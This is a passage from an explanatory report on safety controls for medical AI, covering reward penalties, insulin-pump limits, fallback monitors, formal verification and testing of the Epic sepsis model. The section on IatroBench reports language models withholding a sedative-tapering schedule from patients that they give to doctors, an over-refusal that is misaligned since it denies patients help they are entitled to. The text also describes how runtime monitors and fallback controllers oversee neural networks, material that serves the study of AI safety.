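| No vasopressors and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressors (over 0.65 µg/kg a minute) | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluids | Blood pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
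| Maximum fluids (over 240 mL an hour) | Blood pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

They then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios, and trained the system again. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decisions, doctors made 21,489 unsafe ones, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. (The rows of the table add up to 22,489. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, although a difference of exactly 1,000 could also be a slip.)

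Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors. However, about half of that improvement was there before they added the penalty. The penalty removed 1,150 of the unsafe recommendations, or about 6%.

One likely reason is that the table gives a single recommendation for everyone in a state. Suppose a tenth of the patients in one state have a blood pressure below 55, and the penalty for withholding treatment from them is 30 points. Averaged over everyone in the state, the penalty is only 3 points. If withholding treatment otherwise scores more than 3 points higher for the group as a whole, the system will still recommend it for all of them. A larger penalty would probably remove more of the unsafe recommendations, but it would also make the system more likely to recommend treatment for patients who do not need it.

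### Blocking the four actions

The developers could instead add a filter that checks each patient's measurements and replaces any recommendation that matches an unsafe scenario with the best permitted alternative. This would reduce unsafe recommendations from 18,929 to zero without retraining, and the same filter would work on a neural network. But the filter would produce that zero by definition, so the result would not show that patients did better.

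Two of the four scenarios are failures to treat, so the filter would have to select a treatment and might select a poor one. A recommendation of 21 mL of fluid an hour would pass the filter, although it is hardly safer than 20 mL.

The filter would also miss any hazard that nobody had defined. Festor and colleagues mention the example of giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician does not account for a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which go against usual practice. None of the four scenarios covers such changes.

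Even for defined hazards, the filter depends on correct measurements. Habli and colleagues note that electronic records miss some fluid losses, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A filter that used the same records could make the same mistake. A doctor might also ignore a very strange blood test result because the sample was probably faulty, whereas a simple filter would act on the number.

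### Limits on automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery systems for diabetes already use hard limits. Such a system, also called an artificial pancreas, combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that sets the dose. The most urgent danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can cause seizures and coma.

A suspension rule stops insulin when glucose is low. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a pump that does this for up to two hours if the patient does not respond to an alarm. Newer pumps use predictions. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, one model stops insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above a user-set limit and the software predicts that glucose will come within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump would stop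 insulin at a reading of 125 if the software predicted a reading of 80 half an hour later.

*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found ten randomised trials and one observational study of these rules, with 1,130 participants altogether. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies* reports that suspension rules reduce moderate and severe hypoglycaemia, especially at night, and that predictive rules work better.

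Complete automated systems also help reduce low blood glucose. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days and a pump with a sensor for another 12. The typical share of time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the automated system and 3.5% with the pump and sensor. The automated system adjusts doses continuously, so the trial does not show how much any limit contributed.

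A fixed limit on insulin delivery cannot rule out low glucose, because a pump can withhold insulin but cannot take back what it has already delivered. For example, *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which a neural network received less reward when glucose left the healthy range, and a separate rule stopped insulin below 80 mg/dL. None of the 30 simulated patients fell below 50 mg/dL, but all of them spent between 0.1% and 2.0% of the time below 70. Zhao and colleagues did not test the penalty and the rule separately.

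The system also caps the dose. The network can only produce a number between 0 and 1, which the software can scale to the permitted range. This makes the system inherently safe against doses above that range, whereas the suspension rule is an external control. However, the simulated pump allowed doses of up to 30 units, more than 50 times the largest dose the network chose in testing (0.52 units). A cap that high would still allow doses far larger than the patients needed.

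Sensor errors can defeat these limits or make them harmful. A falsely low reading stops insulin that the patient needs, although studies have so far found only mild rises in glucose afterwards. Zhao and colleagues' safety module also raises doses when glucose is high and rising. Its formula multiplies the dose by about 2.5 when a reading of 225 follows one of 200, so a falsely high reading could cause the hypoglycaemia that the module is meant to prevent.

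### Fallback controllers

A suspension rule is a simple version of a design called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor checks for danger, and a simple backup controller takes over when necessary. In one system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

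The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover whose backup is to brake. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 0.8 metres a second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 0.2 metres. Phan and colleagues add safety margins of 0.21 metres, so the backup must take over before an obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. Nothing in this calculation depends on how the neural network works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, went further and proved a version safe without using internal information about either controller.

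Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas whose backup switches off the pump. They deliberately used a poorly trained network. In all 1,000 test runs, the network on its own reached a point where switching off the pump could no longer prevent low blood sugar. The monitor is meant to switch to the backup before that point. While the backup was in control, the researchers trained the network further, penalizing the actions that the monitor had blocked. The retrained network never reached that point in the same 1,000 runs.

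The penalty worked far better here than in the AI Clinician, but the training and test runs used the same mathematical model of a patient. The monitor also uses that model to simulate what will happen next. If a real patient absorbs insulin differently, the monitor may act too late.

A fallback controller also needs a safe action to take. Switching off an insulin pump is fairly safe for an hour or two, but in sepsis, stopping all treatment can be one of the hazards listed in Festor and colleagues' table.

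### Limits inside the network and on its task

Developers can also build a limit into a network's weights by making it monotonic in a chosen input, so that raising the input can never lower the output. Take a risk model with one layer of units between the inputs and the score:

$$\text{score} = c + \sum_k v_k \max(0,\; w_k x + r_k).$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 if not, and $r_k$ is what the other inputs contribute to unit $k$. The weight $w_k$ connects asthma to the unit, and $v_k$ connects the unit to the score. If training keeps every product $v_k w_k$ at zero or above, recording asthma can never lower the score, whatever the patient's other results are.

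This limit would have stopped the pneumonia networks of the 1990s from treating recorded asthma as protective. But it would not cover related inputs such as wheezing, and neither would deleting the asthma graph from the additive model. Developers also need to know which direction of change in an input is dangerous. A monotonic limit does not suit blood pressure, for example, because very low and very high values are both harmful.

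Hospitals can instead limit the model's task. If a model only sets the order in which radiologists read X-rays, and they read all of them the same day, a mistake delays a reading by a few hours at most. If it selects which X-rays nobody will read, a mistake may go unnoticed until the patient is seriously ill. The first task is safer even with the same network, though a delay of a few hours can still harm a patient with a collapsed lung.

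### Errors within the limits

Fixed limits cannot prevent a wrong diagnosis, because a classifier must be able to label patients healthy. They work best against actions that are wrong for nearly every patient, such as giving an enormous dose of insulin, and few diagnoses are wrong for nearly every patient.

Limits can also block treatment that an unusual patient needs. After some kinds of bleeding around the brain, the arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high. A filter that blocks maximum vasopressor doses at high blood pressure could reject this treatment. Festor and colleagues think doctors knowingly made some of the "unsafe" decisions for reasons like this. Some of the patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably near the end of life. Zero "unsafe" decisions is therefore not necessarily the best result.

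A hospital could make exceptions for certain diagnoses or let doctors override the limit. Either change makes the action possible again, so safety depends on the recorded diagnosis or the doctor's judgement.

### Safety training of language models

Most harmful answers from a language model are also within its permitted outputs. Advice on reducing a sedative may help one patient and endanger another, so developers cannot simply ban certain sentences. They rely largely on safety training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the model is trained to favor the kinds of answers that rate highly. Like the AI Clinician's penalty, this training leaves unsafe outputs possible and may not carry over to a question phrased in a new way.

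Tests still find unsafe answers from models that have had safety training. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a physician-led test of four chatbots on 222 questions from patients. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested newer models on 1,100 dangerous requests that look like realistic medical questions about subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the answers.

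| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% |

Safety training can work very well, but GPT-5.5 gave far more unsafe answers than GPT-5.3, so a newer version is not always safer. Comparing the two Llama models suggests that UltraMedical's further training on medical material undid much of its safety training. A different medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers only 4.8% of the time, so medical training does not always have this effect. Still, developers who retrain a model have to test its safety again, whereas a limit in a pump's software stays the same when the model changes.

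A model can also do harm by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models, including some from 2026, on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

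Safety training may contribute to omissions. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, argues that developers punish harmful statements heavily and harmful silence hardly at all. Let $p$ be the chance that a full answer does harm, $C$ the penalty for a harmful answer and $O$ the penalty for withholding a useful one. Refusing is the better choice for the model when

$$pC > (1-p)\,O.$$

If $C$ is 100 and $O$ is 1, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%, even though a full answer would help the other 99% of patients.

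In one of Gringras's scenarios, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus gave no dose-reduction schedule in any of its five answers, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a new prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the question, it gave a schedule all five times.

Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to patients left out more than answers to doctors. The average gap on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.38 by one scoring method and 0.22 by another. The exact size is uncertain because 87% of the responses with a harmful omission under the first method had none under the second. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary questions.

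### Alignment plausibility

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, July 2026) proposed a standard for judging this kind of training. Regulators often ask for biological plausibility, a credible account of how a treatment or test works in the body. Under the proposed standard, developers of medical language models would give a similar account of why a system should behave well. It would cover the values they chose, the training that instils them, and the oversight that detects problems during use, with evidence that the system follows those values in practice.

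The proposal focuses on mental health, where Williams and colleagues consider external controls insufficient. A filter can catch a message that encourages self-harm, but it is much less likely to catch a chatbot that makes someone dependent on it over several months, because each message may be harmless on its own. They want developers to specify values in more clinical detail than "be helpful", for example that a chatbot should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it.

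Their argument against relying on filters alone is convincing for slow harms like these, but the alternative is still a form of penalty. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that training often uses one model's judgements in place of the intended values, and that developers have few reliable ways to detect failures before release. They think regulators should adopt the standard anyway to encourage developers to create better methods. Until those methods exist, a plausible account could give false reassurance. Festor and colleagues also had a plausible account, since they named four hazards and trained the AI Clinician to avoid them. Only a count of the results showed that 94% of the unsafe recommendations remained.

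## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

A penalty makes a dangerous output less likely, but developers still have to find out how often it occurs. For some networks, a computer can prove that no input in a given range produces that output. Engineers call this formal verification. It can work on opaque networks because a computer can calculate limits on the combined result of millions of simple steps, even if no person can follow them.

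A proof can only cover a property that somebody has written as a formula, such as that the dose never exceeds a maximum. Nobody can write a formula for "this scan shows a tumour", so no proof can show that a network's diagnoses are correct.

### Specifications

A specification for a network $h$ consists of an input region $X$ and a required output property $P$. The verifier, which is the software that looks for a proof, tries to show that

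$$P(h(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X.$$

For an insulin recommender, $X$ might contain every adult whose glucose is below 4 mmol/L, and $P$ might require a dose of zero. Unlike a test on a limited number of patients, a proof covers every combination of values in $X$, including those too rare to appear in any hospital's records.

The most common specification for images is robustness. Here $X$ contains every image that differs from a given one by at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel, and $P$ requires the network to give all of them the same label. Computers usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows each pixel to become one step lighter or darker.

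### A proof by hand

Take a small network with two inputs and two units:

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\; x_1).$$

Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and the developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds −0.1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4. The second unit's output lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The method therefore places $y$ between 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. An upper limit of 0 is too high to prove the property.

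The limit is too high because the method treats the two units as unrelated. For $y$ to reach 0, $x_1$ would have to be 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second. Neither unit's total is negative in this region, so $y = (x_1 - x_2) - x_1 = -x_2$, and the true range is −0.4 to −0.2.

Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.5 and repeating the calculation for each half gives tighter limits:

| Range of $x_1$ | First unit | Second unit | $y$ |
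|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.5 to −0.1 |

The two halves cover the whole region, so this proves that $y$ never exceeds −0.1. To prove the stricter property that $y$ never exceeds −0.19, the developer would have to cut the range of $x_1$ into 20 pieces. Splitting the range of each additional input multiplies the number of pieces, so halving the range of each of 20 inputs would produce more than a million.

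### Exact and approximate verifiers

Interval bound propagation is an approximate method. Its ranges always contain every possible output but may be too wide, in which case it gives no answer. Better approximate methods track formulas as well as ranges, so they would cancel out $x_1$ in the example.

An exact verifier works with patterns of which units are on (with a positive total) and which are off. Fixing a pattern reduces the whole network to a simple formula like $-x_2$, so the verifier can check whether any input violates the specification. With enough time, it always finds either such an input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers can rule out most of them quickly in practice, but Mohseni, Yu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast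 for every network.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each method had up to 15 minutes for each of 20 problems. The average times exclude runs that reached this limit.

| Method | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0.06 seconds |
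| Better approximation | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.69 seconds |
| Exact | 8 | 3 | 9 | 58 seconds |

The exact method proved fewer properties than the better approximation because it ran out of time on nine problems. Leading verifiers therefore combine the two methods. They start with an approximation and split the problem only where the result is too imprecise.

### Verification competitions

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was one of the first tools to give exact answers about deep networks. Its main test used 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Some of the original checks took days, and others did not finish.

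Progress since then has been rapid. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

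The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. "Solved" does not mean "safe", because a counterexample also counts as a solution. The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on four sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
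| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. Some of the VGG-16 problems changed only one pixel, which makes a proof much easier. The transformers have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters, but their attention mechanism requires more complicated calculations than the units in the worked example. Easy problems had also been removed from the transformer set. Language models are also transformers, and usually far larger, so proofs about a whole medical chatbot are still far from feasible.

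Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is somewhat suspect because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who proposed the transformer problems had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to resist small changes, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. When trained to withstand changes of 2/255, it labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that the label was stable for 66.0%. When trained to withstand changes of 8/255, it labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove stability for 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these photographs correctly. If the trade-off were similar for X-rays,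 a hospital would lose many correct diagnoses in exchange for protection against barely visible changes.

### Errors in verifiers and software

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The competition's organisers judged that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require a checkable record when a verifier reports that a property holds. The organisers want to introduce this requirement eventually.

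Verifiers also often treat a network's calculations as exact, whereas real software rounds them. A dose that is just within the limit in exact arithmetic could be just over it on a particular chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 912 pieces of code whose correct answers are known in advance. For an insulin dose, a small safety margin would probably cover rounding errors, so they are a less serious problem than a mistake in the specification.

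### Proofs for medical images, signals and text

Networks that process medical images are difficult to verify because the images contain so many pixels. Tumlin and colleagues say that exact verification fails for networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray, for example as lung or background. They instead use a probabilistic method that runs the network on randomly chosen inputs and estimates a range for its outputs.

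The method was demonstrated on an object detector, with changes of up to 1/255 and 9,230 random inputs for each property. It guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of new inputs chosen in the same way will give outputs within the range. This is useful, but it is closer to statistical testing than to proof, because it allows up to one input in 1,000 to give an output outside the range and does not apply to inputs chosen in a different way.

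*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that the probability of an error under realistic image corruption is a more practical measure for medical images than the worst case. This is reasonable for accidental changes, since no one is choosing the noise in a scan to fool the network. However, this probability, like average error, can hide failures concentrated in a small group of patients.

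Robustness proofs also give little protection against the shortcuts found in chest X-ray networks. A metal marker changes some pixels by far more than 1/255, and the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department differed from the others at almost every pixel. Both changes lie well outside the region a typical proof covers. A network could have a robustness proof for every image in the test set and still rely on the hospital's markings.

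Signals with fewer inputs are easier to handle. *VNN* (2023) makes networks easier to verify, including detectors of epileptic seizures and irregular heart rhythms.

The 2026 competition included small networks that could filter text for chatbots. One set of problems used two collections of sentences, one about harmful medical advice and the other about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. A language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, treated as a point in space. The researchers rephrased a sentence in many ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier checked whether the filter gave the same label throughout the box. The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

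The 418 proofs might not cover a patient's own wording, which could fall outside the box. A counterexample might be a point that does not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also cover only the filter, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the chatbot behind it.

### A proof about antibiotic doses

Proof is better suited to dosing, where designers can often state the danger as a number. For example, *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) describes the goal of an artificial pancreas as keeping glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. The paper's controller is a conventional formula rather than a neural network.

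*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety property for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

The proof relies on a standard model of how a drug enters and leaves the blood. In this model, one unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most

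$$m = \frac{k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t^*} - e^{-k_a t^*}\right), \qquad t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}.$$

Here $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, $V$ is the volume through which it spreads, and $t^*$ is the time from the dose to the peak. If $c$ is the current concentration, $f(c)$ the network's dose and $L$ the safe limit, the verifier has to show that

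$$c + m f(c) \le L$$

for every patient in the permitted range. Suppose the limit is 20 mg/L, the current level is 14 mg/L, and 100 mg of the drug adds at most 2 mg/L. The network may then give up to 300 mg.

Sirman and colleagues extended this result from one dose to any number of doses. Doses must be at least $t^*$ apart, so when the next dose is due, the concentration from each earlier dose has already peaked and can only fall. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the limit if the inequality holds at every dose. They verified this part of the argument with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

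This is an impressive result for an opaque network, but it has several limitations as evidence of safety for patients:

- The model assumes that patients swallow the drug. Hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- The proof covers white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, but a count of 6,000 is normal. It also excludes patients who weigh more than 100 kg or have a temperature above 40°C.
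- The absorption and elimination rates stay fixed. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, the drug leaves the body more slowly and the proof no longer applies.
- The property limits only overdoses. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. They present it as a test of the method.

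A hard limit could provide the same guarantee more simply. Software could calculate $(L-c)/m$ before each dose and reduce any larger recommendation to that amount. Nobody would then need to verify the network itself, though the second part of the proof would still be valuable because it shows that limiting each dose is enough to keep the concentration safe indefinitely. Proofs about the network are more useful where no simple cap can ensure safety.

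Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, propose an insulin controller that has formal guarantees and does not require a model of each patient. They argue that existing methods either need an accurate model or lack such guarantees.

### Properties without a formula

Proofs can cover three kinds of property that matter in medicine. One is stability, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the output. Another is a bound, such as a maximum dose. The third is monotonicity, for example that recording asthma never lowers the predicted risk. A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network, one with asthma recorded and one without. Developers cannot assume that a trained network has this property unless they build it into the weights. In the 2026 competition, tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in one set of problems about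 collision-avoidance networks.

Verifiers can also check some kinds of fairness. Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks trained on census data. For 87% to 89% of the people tested, they proved that changing a sensitive attribute alone would not alter the prediction. A similar proof for a risk score could show that the patient's recorded race has no direct effect. But it would not have exposed the bias in the algorithm that predicted healthcare costs, because that algorithm did not use race as an input.

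None of these properties guarantees a correct diagnosis. A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for a scan and for all nearly identical scans, but that answer may be wrong for all of them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) states the ideal goal as correct classification "for every real-life image of this category", including slightly altered versions. The set of all real images of tumours is difficult to define. Doctors can recognise many of them, but cannot describe the set as a range of pixel values.

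The paper instead proposes using a generative model, a network that produces artificial images. A verifier can then check the classifier on every image the generator could produce from a given range of settings. This covers more realistic changes than adjusting each pixel separately. But if the generator learned from one hospital's scans, it may produce only images that look like that hospital's and may never produce a rare type of tumour. The proof would then not cover cases missing from the training data.

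### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a system needs a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Together these produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The vancomycin network is a small example. Its world model is the equation for drug concentration, its specification is the safe limit, and its verifier is the software that checks the proof.

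Critics of the proposal object that such a proof applies to the model and not to the world. In the vancomycin case, for example, the mathematics is sound but the model describes the wrong way of giving the drug. Phan and colleagues' fallback controller for insulin also depends on a patient model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model need only cover the effects relevant to the specification, and that it should err on the side of caution where possible. This is feasible for drug levels, but a cautious model can limit some patients to a lower dose than they need. Suppose doctors know only that 100 mg of a drug adds between 1 and 3 mg/L, and a patient is 6 mg/L below the limit. The largest dose that is safe in every case is 200 mg, even though some patients could safely take 600 mg and may need it.

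The relevant effects of a medical chatbot include what a patient does after reading its advice. A model would have to predict whether a frightened patient goes to hospital, waits until morning or takes more tablets. Nobody has a model that can do this reliably. A sufficiently cautious model would have to allow for almost any reaction, which would rule out almost any answer the chatbot could give. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger for chatbots than for pumps.

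### Cheaper proofs

AI is reducing the work that verification takes. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, did most of the work on Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. AI systems can also write formal proofs like the one in Rocq. Sirman and colleagues say the time needed for such work currently limits its appeal to industry, so AI could make a real difference for dosing systems.

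The proof about the vancomycin model was valid for the equation the researchers chose, so writing proofs faster would not have corrected the model. Someone with medical knowledge still has to notice that the equation describes a drug taken as tablets when the patient receives it through a drip. AI could help with this too, for example by listing the kinds of patients a specification leaves out, but a doctor would have to judge whether the list is complete.

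An AI system could try to write a specification for "this scan shows a tumour", probably as a very long program. If that program were correct for every scan, the hospital could use it for diagnosis instead of the network. If doctors could not understand the program, a proof that the network matched it would show only that two opaque systems agree.

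## Testing and clinical trials before use

A hospital can test a network by running it on past scans and comparing its answers with the biopsy results, even though nobody can define a tumour with a formula. Alex John London prefers tests like this to explanations because they work on any model, however opaque. They estimate how often a system fails, so that a hospital can decide whether to use it, but they do not remove hazards and can miss failures too rare to turn up during the test.

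Developers can test a model in stages. A retrospective test uses stored records, often from the same hospitals as the training data. External validation repeats the test on patients from elsewhere. In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients, but staff don't see its output. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the system, then compare patient outcomes.

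### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the first version as a form of logistic regression, so experts could probably have read it if Epic had published it. Because Epic kept it secret, outsiders had to test it as a black box.

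Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Their figures imply the following counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

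The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the claimed and actual accuracy of Epic's sepsis model to its labels. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well in a retrospective test with these labels by using signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but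 fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% using data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65, so the poor result at Michigan was not an exception.

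### Differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is based on decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had retrained it. The new version beat the old one at all four, but its performance varied widely.

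| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases studied. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

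The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where cases tend to be more complicated. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, the first version also performed worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

Test results also depend on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. In the second analysis, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both AUCs are correct, but the lower one better reflects what a nurse would experience if the software displayed every alert.

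### Silent trials

Stored records can differ from the data available to a model in use. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood sample was taken, even if it reached the computer two hours later. A retrospective test could therefore give the model a result that would not yet have been available in practice. A silent trial exposes problems like this because the model receives only the data that has arrived by the time it runs.

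Hiding the output also keeps the model from influencing the results. Wong, Currey and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient might then count as a correctly predicted sepsis case. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts, so only the old version ran silently while the new one triggered alerts. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that this bias was small.

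A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the model's output. A model might predict sepsis accurately and still help no one if doctors ignore it or would have treated the same patients anyway.

### The TREWS study

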